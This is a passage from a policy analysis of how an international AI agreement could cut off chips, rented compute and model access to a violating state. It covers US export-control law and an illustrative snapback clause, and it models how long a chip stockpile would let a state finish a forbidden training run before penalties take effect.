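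Moonshot expects the loss of overseas compute to be serious. It usually puts out a major release about every six months, and people familiar with the matter told reporters that the gap could grow to a year or more if it lost that compute entirely. If the gap depended only on compute, a doubling would mean that about half of Moonshot's usable compute is abroad. But other things have changed too, because American developers have made it harder to train on their models' answers. That had already delayed Z.AI's next flagship, which has roughly 3 trillion parameters, and one source said the new rule could delay it into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

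These are anonymous accounts from companies with an interest in how Washington sees the rule, and nobody can yet compare them with results. They suggest that the tenant loses its chips at once but its existing models keep working, so the damage shows only when its next model is late.

### How much compute China rents

The size of the penalty also depends on how much compute a country rents. Nobody outside the cloud companies knows how much China rents, and King's estimates range from 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents.

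The upper figure starts from the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide between 2022 and 2025. King subtracts sales to China and to companies that do not offer cloud services, which leaves about 16 million, and then the chips that American frontier developers use, which leaves 11 million. Sorting through the remaining owners brings the total to 9 million. China could reach this figure only by renting every chip that is commercially available. The lower figure adds up rentals that journalists and companies have reported. King thinks the true number is probably close to the lower figure, and mentions a simulation by analysts at the newsletter ChinaTalk that gives about 1 million.

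King estimates that even the low figure would raise China's AI compute by more than 60%, which implies that China owns about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. Other counts are much higher. For ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, one analyst tried to count every chip China had obtained by any means. Before the two compared results, a colleague estimated how much compute the country's models would need and reached nearly the same total, about 2.8 million. ChinaTalk acknowledges that both could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out. The counts may also cover different dates, and an estimate based on demand could include some rented chips.

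| If Chinese companies rent 670,000 and own | Rentals add | A complete cut-off removes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 million H100-equivalents | about 60% | about 38% of the total |
| 2.8 million H100-equivalents | about 24% | about 19% of the total |

Either way, ending the rentals would remove a large part of China's compute as soon as the providers acted, while ending chip deliveries would remove none on the first day. But a supplier cannot cut off tenants it does not know about. King was not aware of any provider sharing these figures with the US government, and the Carnegie Endowment counts at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities that sought restricted technology through clouds in third countries. The November rule requires data centres to investigate who owns their customers, and those records could become more useful to an AI agreement than the restriction itself.

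### Models served and models copied

A developer can offer a model by keeping the weights on its own servers and answering requests over the internet, or by handing over a copy of the weights. It can cut off access to its servers at least as easily as a cloud provider can cut off rented compute, but it cannot take back weights it has handed over.

In June 2024 OpenAI told developers in China that it would block their traffic from 9 July, about two weeks later. It had never officially supported China, but developers there were using its models anyway. Chinese competitors quickly offered them free usage and help with switching. In September 2025 Anthropic went further and barred companies more than half owned by firms from China or other unsupported countries, wherever those companies operated. OpenAI and Anthropic are private companies, and each made its decision under its own terms of service.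 An agreement that promised access to models would have to bind the companies that develop them, as well as their government, both to provide access and to withdraw it.

Customers who lose access to a model keep the answers they have already received, and they can use them for distillation, which means training a model on the output of a more capable one. American developers have been closing off this route. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes both the US government and American AI companies clamping down on methods that Chinese developers have long relied on. Z.AI's delay suggests that losing access to a rival's answers can slow a developer down even when it has its own models and chips, and that blocking an account in the middle of a project is therefore worth doing, even though this doesn't recover the answers already collected.

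American law has no specific control on copied model weights that a snapback clause could restore. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) introduced one for the weights of certain advanced closed models, but the government never enforced it, and the November 2026 rule removed it. Drafters who wanted to offer weights under licence would need a new control, which would only help with copies that had not yet left the country.

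Many developers, including Moonshot, Z.AI and Nvidia, publish their models' weights for anyone to download. Nvidia presented new open models in December 2026 with the slogan "own your own intelligence" (Martindale 2026, *Nvidia debuts new AI models at GTC Washington*). A state that loses access to a model hosted abroad can run an open model instead, with little hardware. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so ten can hold the weights of a 750-billion-parameter model at one byte each, and sixteen leave enough spare memory to run it. Sixteen is also the largest cluster that Scher and colleagues would allow outside declared facilities. That many chips could serve a ministry or laboratory, though a whole country would need far more.

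The penalty for losing a served model is therefore the gap between it and the best open one. If the open model is six months behind, the state is set back about six months. That delay could matter a great deal in cyber defence, where an opponent may have the newer model, but very little in translating documents or helping with tax forms. Businesses would also have to adapt their software to a different model, which is expensive but usually takes weeks or months.

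### The trade-off for the recipient

| What the deal grants | What the recipient holds | What the supplier can cut | How soon | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | The hardware | New deliveries, parts, repairs, software updates | At the next shipment, with effects that build over years | Every chip already delivered |
| Rented compute | A contract and login details | The service | Within minutes technically; 90 days for existing customers under the US rule | Models, data and checkpoints copied home |
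| Models: served online | Login details | The service | Within minutes; about two weeks in OpenAI's case | Past answers and anything trained on them |
| Models: copied weights | The model | Newer versions | Never, for the existing copy | The model, for as long as there are chips to run it |

A supplier worried about cheating would offer rented compute or access to models it hosts. But a recipient would want chips or model weights if it feared the supplier might cut off access over a trade dispute, an election result or an honest disagreement about the evidence.

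Suppose a recipient is offered five years of rented compute and thinks there is a 20% chance, at the start of each year, that the supplier will end the service without good reason. It can then expect about 2.7 years of use (0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + 0.8⁴ + 0.8⁵), whereas its own chips would give it all five years if they lasted. The supplier would have to offer nearly twice as much rented compute to make up for the risk, and even that would not satisfy a government whose hospitals or armed forces could not tolerate a sudden loss of service.

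At a 5% risk, the same rental is worth about 4.3 years. The supplier can therefore make revocable access more attractive by restricting its own power to revoke it, for example with a narrow trigger, a published standard of evidence or a quick appeal. It could also let a recipient own enough chips for its essential services and rent the much larger clusters that frontier training needs. A false accusation would then be less of a threat to a recipient that kept to the agreement's limits, but one that broke them would still lose the machines best suited to a large training run.

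## How export-control law can restore restrictions by default

The American government can stop chip exports quickly and with few legal obstacles, but it can just as easily let them continue. The harder problem for a snapback clause is making the restrictions return even when the officials in charge would rather allow exports.

### The statute behind the controls

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the President authority over exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. The Bureau of Industry and Security exercises most of this authority through the Export Administration Regulations. The Act's statement of policy lists the purposes that controls may serve, including "obligations and commitments under international agreements and arrangements". An AI agreement would therefore give the bureau a lawful reason to control chips, and the word "arrangements" suggests that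 a political deal short of a treaty would also qualify.

The same policy requires the government to use export controls only after fully considering the effect on the American economy, and only as far as necessary. If officials drafted the restrictions during the negotiations, they could settle these questions then instead of in the week after a breach.

Most federal agencies have to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and wait before it takes effect, and people harmed by the rule can ask a court to review it. The U.S. Code exempts nearly all export-control work from the laws that require these steps and allow that review. The President must notify one committee in each chamber of Congress of a planned amendment to the export regulations and explain the reasons, but there is no minimum notice period. The remote-access rule could therefore take effect three days after filing. The bureau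 can also postpone a restriction without consulting the public, and anyone who objects has little basis for a lawsuit.

### How a licence begins and ends

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial* sets out the procedure for an individual licence. Within nine days of registering an application, the bureau approves it, announces that it intends to refuse it, or refers it to other departments, usually Defense, Energy and State. Those departments have 30 days to respond. If one sends no reasoned recommendation in that time, the bureau treats it as having no objection. Disagreements go up through two committees and a review board to the President. The process should take no more than 90 days, excluding certain delays, such as the time the State Department takes to obtain assurances from the buyer's government.

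The licence names the goods, the users and the permitted use, caps the quantity and value, and can carry further conditions. It normally lasts four years, but the bureau may revise, suspend or revoke it "in whole or in part, without notice", and may order a shipment in transit to return or unload at any port of call. An applicant whom the bureau intends to refuse gets 20 days to respond, so a company has more procedural protection before it receives a licence than afterwards. The bureau revoked eight Huawei-related licences in the first half of 2024, according to Export Compliance Daily (2024), without naming the companies that held them.

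An agreement could loosen the controls in several places, and the way back differs for each:

- **Review policy.** The bureau could keep the licence requirement but approve applications it used to refuse. Restoring the old policy would then affect only new applications. A licence issued a month before the breach would still have almost four years to run unless the bureau revoked it.
- **Licence requirement.** The bureau could let the chips go without a licence at all. Under its own regulations, buyers are then no longer bound by conditions they accepted on earlier purchases. A ban on resale or a duty to admit auditors would lapse for chips already installed, and restoring the requirement later would not obviously revive it.
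- **Individual licences.** The bureau could write into each licence that it expires when an inspectorate finds a breach. This needs no change to the regulations, which already allow special conditions and shorter periods.

A supplier probably does best to keep the licence requirement, approve applications generously and give every licence an expiry condition. This involves more paperwork than dropping the requirement, but the supplier keeps some legal control over the chips it has delivered.

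### The Affiliates Rule

The closest working example of a default in American export control comes from the Affiliates Rule, which is unrelated to AI limits. The bureau keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive controlled goods. A listed company could get around it by buying through an unlisted subsidiary. On 30 September 2025 the bureau published the Affiliates Rule, which extended the restrictions to any company that listed parties own by 50% or more, directly or indirectly. Listed parties' shares are added together, so the rule would cover a company in which two listed companies each held 25%. It also covered affiliates of companies on a separate list of military end users and of parties under certain sanctions.

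A month later, Trump and Xi agreed on a trade truce in Busan. The United States suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year from 10 November 2025, while China suspended its newest rare-earth controls. The bureau issued a stay instead of repealing the rule, which left its text in place but stopped it from operating for a set time. Morrison Foerster's *United States and China Reach Trade Agreement* explained that the rule would return automatically on 10 November 2026 unless the bureau made another rule, and advised companies to use the year to prepare.

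The Affiliates Rule did not return on that date. After the Washington summit in September 2026, Treasury Secretary Bessent said a two-month extension of the truce would give both sides "more time to see what we can do on the economic front", as AsiaOne's *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026) reports. The bureau filed its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) on 5 November and published it on 9 November, the day the stay was due to end. The document is a few pages long, mostly about paperwork requirements. The bureau took no comments on the extension and put off considering those it had received on the original rule. The stay now lasts until 10 January 2027, when the rule will return unless officials act again.

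American law can therefore suspend a fully written restriction and bring it back without a new decision. Exporters can read the suspended text, so they know exactly what will return. An AI agreement could use the same mechanism for chips.

However, the Affiliates Rule is set to return on a specific date, whether or not China complies, and a violation would not bring it back sooner. The suspension is also very easy to extend. The administration needed only a short document from one agency, whereas supporters of the Iran deal needed nine votes in the Security Council and no veto to keep UN sanctions lifted.

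Washington extended the stay because it wanted more time for talks about tariffs and farm goods, which have little to do with who owns a listed company's subsidiaries. Morrison Foerster noted at the time of the first stay that the rule was not specific to China, and that changing its timetable in bilateral trade talks was widely seen as a departure from past practice. If the stay of an AI chip restriction became part of a wider truce, a government might renew the stay to protect the truce even when it suspected a breach of the AI agreement.

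Congress could solve this by statute. A regulation in which the bureau promised never to extend a stay would not be enough, because the bureau could amend it. One bill, the AI Overwatch Act, would make the administration notify lawmakers before AI chips are exported to China and other adversaries and let Congress block the sales, according to Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026). The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill 42 to 2 in January 2026 despite opposition in the White House, Roll Call (2026) reported. A similar law could require congressional approval for any extension that lacked proof of the recipient's compliance.

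### What Washington has done with its discretion

Without a default, officials decide whether restrictions return, and they changed course several times in 2025 and 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) covers the earlier changes.

| Control | Imposed | Relaxed | What Washington received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence requirement for Nvidia's H20 | April 2025 | August 2025 | 15% of the proceeds |
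| Licence requirement for chip-design software | May 2025 | July 2025 | Chinese licences for rare-earth magnets |
| Affiliates Rule | September 2025 | November 2025 | A trade truce, with suspended Chinese controls |
| Near-automatic refusal of chips in the H200's class | 2022 | January 2026 | A 25% tariff |

Nvidia designed the H20, a weaker chip, for China to stay within earlier limits. The administration restricted it in April 2025 on national security grounds, then let Nvidia sell it and AMD sell its MI308 in return for a share of the proceeds. The Congressional Research Service points to two possible legal problems. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act forbids the bureau to charge for considering or issuing a licence.

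The more serious problem for a snapback clause is that, after seeing Washington lift a security restriction within four months for money, a state could reasonably expect to bargain its way out of a penalty. Chatham House's *Trump's AI chip deal with Nvidia and AMD sets a dangerous precedent* (2025) argues that if the chip was too dangerous to export, a 15% payment did not make it safer.

The January 2026 policy on more powerful chips came with more conditions. It covers Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, and CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, goes through its terms:

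- The bureau considers each application separately instead of presuming refusal.
- China may receive no more than half as many of each chip as American customers have bought.
- Exporters must certify that the sales will not delay American orders and that military-linked or blacklisted users will not get access to the chips.
- Exporters must describe how their customers screen people who use the chips remotely.
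- An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before they go to China. This brings them into the country, where the government can collect the 25% as an import tariff.

CNAS considers the safeguards almost entirely unenforceable. A buyer in China can pass chips to another company or rent them out, and Chinese law can require the buyer to help the military. CNAS also describes the rule as a statement of current policy, because the administration can change it at any time and approve sales above the cap. None of the rule's terms depends on what the Chinese government does about AI, so China could start a training run that alarmed every other government without violating the rule.

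In November 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) disclosed that companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China. The bureau had approved 879,868 of them, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). This is close to CNAS's January estimate that the cap would allow the equivalent of nearly 900,000 H200s.

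EconoTimes (2026) reports that the approvals date from December 2025 to May 2026, but the tables, dated 11 May, mark them "Approved, not shipped". Nvidia reportedly stopped shipping H200s to China despite holding some licences, and China has also limited purchases. The records do not show whether any of the approved chips arrived later.

Undelivered chips are the easiest part of a concession to take back, because the bureau could cancel all of them by revoking the licences. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, and an MI325X is somewhat faster, so each counts as at least one H100-equivalent. If all the approved chips arrived, they would add at least 30% to China's stock if that stock is 2.8 million H100-equivalents, as ChinaTalk counts it, or at least 80% if it is 1.1 million, as King's figures imply.

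The records also show problems that the drafters of an AI agreement would have to address. Tencent and ByteDance each received approval for 150,000 chips, because Nvidia could sell each group 75,000 and AMD could sell another 75,000 to a subsidiary. A limit per customer would have to count a whole corporate group's purchases from all suppliers. Inquisitr notes that the Pentagon added some buyers to its list of alleged Chinese military companies only after the bureau had approved their licences, so the agreement should also specify whether a later listing ends a licence. The law normally keeps licensing information confidential, and Mast had to use a special power to release it. The parties to an agreement would need these figures published regularly to know how much access was still outstanding.

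### Conditional sales to the Gulf

The United States has attached stricter conditions to chips for the Gulf. In May 2025 it agreed with the United Arab Emirates on a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, which the Emirati company G42 would build and American companies would help to operate. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and the Saudi company Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, provided they met security and reporting requirements.

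These conditions cover how the buyers protect and account for the chips, but don't limit which models they may train. Washington can revoke export licences without notice under its general powers, but those powers don't require it to act after a violation or specify which violations would lead to revocation. Washington also has leverage through the American operators at the Abu Dhabi campus, since it can order them to stop serving a customer even after the hardware has arrived.

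An earlier American plan would have given Gulf buyers a clearer schedule. Under the AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025, which was not enforced, a company in a country such as the Emirates or Saudi Arabia could have applied for special status. According to *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, the company's ceiling would have risen from about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 to 270,000 at the end of 2026 and 320,000 at the end of 2027. The company would have needed approval from four federal departments and, preferably, an assurance from its own government.

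A rising ceiling suits a snapback clause because a recipient that breaks the terms loses the increases still to come. A company that broke them at the end of 2025 would have forfeited more than two-thirds of its eventual allowance. The effect fades as the schedule runs out, so an agreement would need to keep adding years to it. CSIS also warned that wealthy states might respond to their dependence on Washington's goodwill by building an alternative with one another or turning to open-source models. A published standard for losing access would remove some of the uncertainty, but these states would still depend on Washington.

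### An illustrative clause

The clause below combines a suspended rule, like the Affiliates Rule, with a trigger that depends on conduct. The periods are only examples.

1. **Standing rule.** Before the first delivery, each supplier publishes the full restrictions as a final rule and suspends them for 180 days. It may renew the suspension only if an independent inspectorate has certified within the past 30 days that the recipient is keeping to the limits.
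2. **Finding of breach.** Any party may file a complaint. Within 21 days, the inspectorate decides by majority whether the recipient has exceeded the training limit, moved chips out of declared sites or refused an inspection. Neither the accuser nor the accused has a vote.
3. **Notice.** The inspectorate publishes a finding of breach on the day it decides. Suppliers halt all deliveries from that moment.
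4. **Cure.** The recipient has 14 days to end the breach and let inspectors confirm it.
5. **Return.** Without that confirmation, the suspension ends after the fourteenth day and every licence issued under the agreement expires. The recipient's own obligations continue. No supplier may suspend the restrictions again until the inspectorate issues a new certificate.
6. **Goods in transit.** Suppliers recall chips that have not reached the recipient's territory and refund the buyer.
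7. **Parallel rules.** Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea keep equivalent suspended rules in their own law, and the same finding ends every suspension.

The restrictions would return at most 35 days after a complaint, compared with about 65 under the Iran deal.

### Where the clause could stall

The best evidence of a secret training run may come from an intelligence service that refuses to reveal its source. The certificates offer a second way to restore the controls, because an inspectorate that cannot confirm compliance can withhold the next one. The suspension of controls then lapses within 180 days, and nobody has to prove a breach. But this also gives an opponent of the deal a way to destroy it. If a government blocked appointments to the inspectorate, as Russia and China did with the UN panel on Iran, nobody could issue certificates, and a recipient that had complied would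 lose its access to chips. The recipient could ask for an automatic 60-day extension when the missing certificate was not its fault, but someone would have to decide whose fault it was.

American exporters are liable largely for what they know, and the Congressional Research Service identifies this "knowledge" standard as a limit on enforcement. The clause gives exporters notice by requiring the inspectorate to publish the finding, because the Commerce Secretary could delay the penalty if it depended on the Secretary publishing the finding. American regulations would have to give the inspectorate's announcement legal force in advance, and an administration that distrusts international bodies may insist on making the announcement itself.

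During a cure period, a recipient can reopen a site to inspectors or return chips to a declared data centre, but it cannot undo a finished training run. Inspectors could watch it delete the weights but could not prove that no other copy existed. Drafters might deny any cure for a finished run, but a recipient that had accidentally gone slightly over the limit would then have less reason to cooperate. Drafters could also allow each recipient only one cure every two years, so that it could not keep breaking the rules and stopping when caught.

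The restrictions return automatically, but current American law would let the bureau suspend them again the next day. Doing so would violate the agreement, and other parties could protest. The penalty is much more reliable if Congress has made a certificate a legal condition of any new suspension. Negotiators would need to get this law passed before the first delivery, while the administration still wants Congress to support the deal.

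Chips are light and valuable enough to travel by air, so a recall will catch few of them in transit. Stopping deliveries on the day of the finding matters more. A recipient that imports 50,000 chips a year at a steady rate would receive about 2,900 while the inspectorate considered the complaint, and another 1,900 during the cure period if deliveries continued. It could receive far more by speeding up its orders when it expected a complaint. A monthly quota would prevent this. The supplier would also have to count chips in a distributor's warehouse inside the recipient's territory as delivered, because it could not recover them without the recipient's help.

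If the United States restored its restrictions and the Netherlands did not, the recipient could keep buying Dutch equipment for its own chip factories. According to Quartz, a House investigation found that China had already used differences between American, Japanese and Dutch controls to buy $38 billion of advanced chipmaking equipment in one year. The Export Control Reform Act states that multilateral controls are the most effective and directs the President to seek other governments' cooperation.

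Washington could fill some of the gaps with its foreign direct product rule, which applies American controls to certain goods made abroad with American technology. It has used the rule to cover chips that foreign firms make for Huawei and memory chips from South Korean companies. But an ally that has not agreed to the penalty may resist, and Chatham House argues that the H20 deal made American requests harder to justify to the Dutch, Japanese and South Korean governments. They had accepted large costs because Washington said the controls protected security, and Washington then seemed willing to relax those controls for money.

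The clause can reduce this risk by forbidding any delivery until all the supplier governments have published their suspended rules. A reluctant ally would then delay the concession at the start, instead of delaying the penalty, as it would if the allies were supposed to write their rules after a breach.

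## How far a stockpile blunts the penalty

Restored export controls stop deliveries, so their effect depends on how long a recipient can manage with the chips it already has. Belfield thinks it cannot manage for long, because state-of-the-art chips, which he calls "hard to stockpile", go out of date within years or even months, and a company that stops buying new ones can no longer compete at the frontier.

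That reasoning applies to competition between countries. A government that wants to carry out one forbidden training run needs only enough compute for that run, however much its rivals have. A stockpile that doesn't keep the recipient at the frontier could therefore still let it do what the agreement forbids.

### A model of the stockpile

Suppose deliveries stop when the recipient owns S0 chips, measured in H100-equivalents, and a fraction d of them fail each year. After t years:

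- Stock = S0 × (1 − d)^t + any working chips obtained since the cut-off
- Share of world compute = stock ÷ (W0 × g^t), where W0 is the world's stock at the start and g is the factor by which it grows each year
- Capacity for a fixed task = stock × a^t, where a is the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a developer gets out of each FLOP. If it triples each year (a = 3), a model that takes nine days to train this year will take three days on the same chips next year and one day the year after.

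China is the best-documented case. ChinaTalk's estimate of 2.8 million H100-equivalents includes about 1.03 million that Chinese companies rent abroad. A full cut-off would end those rentals and, on this count, remove more than a third of China's compute. The other 1.8 million are inside the country: about 900,000 from Chinese designers, 460,000 imported legally and 450,000 smuggled in.

The 1.8 million figure is uncertain, but another count comes close to it. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies had just over 5% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, or about a million H100-equivalents. That estimate excludes smuggled chips and chips from smaller Chinese designers. Adding ChinaTalk's figures for both brings the total to about 1.7 million.

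The world total is 20 million, also from the end of 2025. The table below assumes this total grows 2.6-fold a year, the latest annual growth in compute capacity given in Epoch AI's *AI chips*. It also assumes that 9% of chips fail each year and that algorithms improve threefold or sixfold. It leaves out the chips China would keep making or smuggling, and those chips would slow the decline.

| Years after the cut-off | Working stock (H100-equivalents) | Share of world compute | Capacity for a fixed task, a = 3 | Capacity for a fixed task, a = 6 |
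|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.80 million | 9.0% | 1× | 1× |
| 1 | 1.64 million | 3.2% | 2.7× | 5.5× |
| 2 | 1.49 million | 1.1% | 7.5× | 30× |
| 3 | 1.36 million | 0.4% | 20× | 160× |

### Keeping pace with the frontier

Belfield is right about competition, because the recipient's share halves about every eight months and falls to an eighth of its starting level after two years. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's TPU chips, according to Epoch AI. That is more than the whole stock inside China at the start of the table.

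Leading developers' computing power has grown faster than the world total. OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, and its computing power had quadrupled in each of the previous two years. If that rate continued for two more years, OpenAI alone would have nearly nineteen times as much compute as a country limited to its 2025 stock. Belfield thought a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP possible by 2030. At 40% utilisation, 1.8 million H100s would need almost nine years to finish it, even if none of them failed.

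The gap could be wider for running AI agents, which depends heavily on memory and on the links between chips. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. A recipient with older chips would miss the improvements in memory and links as well as the added arithmetic capacity.

Better algorithms do not help the recipient catch up, because its rivals use them too, but it could make better use of the chips it has. In ChinaTalk's demand-side estimate, only about 20% of China's total stock is working at any moment. The rest is in transit, waiting for installation, idle between training runs or held in reserve. The 20% figure is partly a guess, with a plausible range of 10% to 30%. If it is about right, a government that raised the share to 40% would gain as much as by doubling the stock. That would make up for about eight months of decline, but the government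 could do this only once.

### Finishing a forbidden training run

After the cut-off, capacity for a fixed task keeps growing as long as methods improve faster than chips fail, that is, while a × (1 − d) is greater than 1. If 9% of chips fail each year, a 10% yearly gain in efficiency is enough to offset the losses. At the threefold rate, two-thirds of the chips would have to fail every year to cancel the gain.

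A much smaller stock than China's can complete a large run. If one buyer received the 75,000 H200s that American licences reportedly allow per customer, and ran them at 40% utilisation, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would take:

10^26 ÷ (75,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4) ≈ 3.4 million seconds, or about 39 days.

At the Beam model's 21% utilisation, the training run would take 74 days. Either way, the buyer could train a model with five times GPT-4's training compute within three months, without receiving any more chips. When Belfield wrote in 2024, no run had passed 10^26 FLOP, and governments were adopting that figure as the threshold for extra scrutiny. At the $25,000 per chip that Epoch AI uses for the H100 and H200, the chips would cost about $1.9 billion. Servers, networking, buildings and power would cost more, but a government could afford the total.

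China's developers already have more than this between them. ChinaTalk estimates that for training they need a pool of the country's best chips equivalent to about 128,000 H100s. If those chips could all work together, they would complete the same run in 23 days. But they belong to competing companies at different sites, so a government would first have to bring enough of them together.

The proposals assume that progress will keep depending on ever larger amounts of compute. Belfield wrote that they would be "much less motivating" if algorithms improved significantly or developers became better at training across separate sites.

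### Who benefits from better algorithms

Estimates of the algorithmic gain differ by a factor of two. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) uses about threefold a year, a figure from earlier research. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates about sixfold. It puts many tests of AI models on a single scale, so that even models that never took the same test can be compared, and uses that scale to estimate how much less compute each level of capability needed over time.

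After two years, the lower estimate implies a 7.5-fold rise in the recipient's capacity for a fixed task, and the higher estimate implies a 30-fold rise. Both rates describe the field as a whole, though, and a state under restrictions may not learn everything that the leading developers know.

Some better training methods will reach the state anyway, because researchers publish papers, companies release open models, and engineers change jobs. Scher and Thiergart point out that a developer can use a better method in its next training run without waiting for new hardware. They also expect that AI could automate research into such methods relatively early, which would speed up the gains further.

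Finding new methods without outside help would be harder. Developers test many ideas on smaller models before a large run, and Epoch AI estimates that experiments used most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, far more than the final training runs did. A recipient with a fixed stock of chips would have to divide it between looking for better methods and using the ones it had. Some of the newest methods may also rely on features that its older chips lack.

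Even if the recipient gained only 50% a year from research, far less than either estimate, its capacity for a fixed task would almost double in two years. If the research ban in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues worked everywhere, that capacity would instead decline with the recipient's chips, by about 9% a year. But a state that has already broken the training limit is unlikely to respect the research ban, and a few researchers are much harder to find than a data centre.

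### How long chips last

The 9% failure rate is a guess, and how long chips last is disputed, mostly for financial reasons. Cloud companies spread the cost of their chips over five or six years in their accounts. Fortune (2025) reports that the investor Michael Burry called stretching schedules in this way "one of the most common frauds in the modern era". If the critics are right that chips last half as long, a stockpile would shrink quickly.

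Kshirsagar's *Lifespan of AI Chips*, an analysis from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, gives AI chips a useful life of one to three years. Part of its evidence for physical wear is a statement by an unnamed Google architect that heavily used chips survive one or two years, or three at most. The rest of the argument concerns obsolescence. Nvidia's GB200 answers requests four to five times as fast as an H100, so an owner may replace an old chip that still works.

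Goedecke's *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* traces the architect's remark to a social media post by an anonymous investor. The remark seems to come from a paid interview, where the speaker has an incentive to sound confident. Google has said that it has eight-year-old AI chips running at full utilisation, and the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that it had never retired a server with Nvidia's A100, which came out in 2020. Both companies also have an interest in how long chips are thought to last, but they are at least identifiable sources.

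The best measurements Goedecke found come from Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. In its best-cooled section, more than 95% of the graphics processors still worked after three years. After six years, more than 90% still worked in the coolest positions and more than 60% in the warmest. Those six-year figures imply losses of less than 2% and about 8% a year, so 9% is fairly cautious. Newer chips use more power and may fail more often, and heavy AI work may strain them in ways that Titan's work did not.

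A follow-up, Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans*, focuses on what old chips are worth. H100 rental prices fell from a peak of more than $8 an hour to $2.10 in December 2025, while the A100 rented for $1.35. Newer chips do far more work for the same electricity, so a data centre that is short of power has good reason to retire the old ones.

This is a serious problem for a cloud company, but much less of one for a state under export controls. The company compares its H100s with the Blackwell chips it could buy instead. The state cannot buy Blackwells, so it will keep running an inefficient chip as long as the work is worth the electricity. The low rental prices also show that A100s as much as five years old still worked and had customers.

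Even the shortest estimate of chip life leaves the recipient some time. Suppose every chip dies after exactly three years and the recipient bought its stock evenly over the three years before the cut-off. A third of the original stock would fail each year. With algorithms improving threefold a year, capacity for a fixed task would double after one year and triple after two, then fall to zero at the end of the third. The cut-off would eventually prevent the forbidden run, but the recipient would have almost three years to do it first.

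### The enforcement breaking point

As algorithms improve, a violation also becomes easier to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, define an "enforcement breaking point" as the compute threshold at which a policy stops being effective. They start from the principle that any collection of chips large enough to violate an agreement must be under a control regime. The regime has to keep monitored facilities within the rules, bring every new chip into a monitored facility, and find any hidden chips. They conclude that finding hidden chips will fail first.

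Smaller facilities are harder to detect, mostly for physical reasons. A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment, which looks out of place on such a small building. One with 1,000 can use the same kind of rooftop or ground-level chillers as a hospital, hotel or supermarket, and one with 100 fits inside a 12-metre container. One program for spotting data centres in satellite images found every facility above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that this is a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. But a government that tried might hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

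These sizes can be combined with the rates of algorithmic progress. To complete 10^26 FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilisation takes about 32,500 H100s. The number needed for an equally capable model then falls each year:

| Year | H100s needed if a = 3 | H100s needed if a = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 32,500 | 32,500 |
| After 1 year | 10,800 | 5,400 |
| After 2 years | 3,600 | 900 |
| After 3 years | 1,200 | 150 |

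The run would need fewer than 10,000 chips after about 13 months at the threefold rate, or eight months at the sixfold rate. By the end of the second year, the violation would need well under 1% of the chips China would still have, so inspectors could account for more than 99% of the country's chips and still miss the ones used for the violation.

The parties to an agreement can respond by lowering its threshold, as Scher and Thiergart recommend, but this brings more facilities under inspection. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Four proposals in their comparison set a strict limit on training, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. The highest limit gives inspectors more time at first, since 75,000 H200s would need about 13 months to reach it. But after about two years of threefold annual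 gains, a run of 10^26 FLOP would produce a model as capable as one that previously needed 10^27.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect that tracking new chips will keep working longer, because so few firms can make them. Tracking helps limit a recipient that starts with almost nothing. With 5,000 H100s, it would need 19 months to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP, long enough for a supply cut-off to affect its plans. Tracking does little against a country whose stock is already hundreds of times larger.

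### From breach to effect

A penalty that restricts future supplies also takes time to start. Inspectors have to notice the breach, someone has to decide that it happened, and the recipient then has to run short of supplies. Suppose a buyer with 75,000 H200s starts the forbidden run on day 0 and inspectors notice after 30 days. The 30 days is an assumption, since there are no real cases to measure. The illustrative clause then allows 21 days for a finding and 14 for the recipient to end the breach.

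| Event | Day |
|---|---|
| Forbidden run begins | 0 |
| Inspectors notice | 30 |
| Run ends | 39 |
| Inspectorate finds a breach and deliveries stop | 51 |
| Full restrictions return | 65 |
| First monthly delivery missed | By about 81 |
| Share of world compute falls by half | About 290 |

In the last row, which uses the rates for China, the model is finished twelve days before the inspectorate makes its decision. If inspectors noticed on the first day, the full restrictions would return on day 36, three days before the end of the run, but they would not interrupt it because the recipient already has all the chips it needs to continue.

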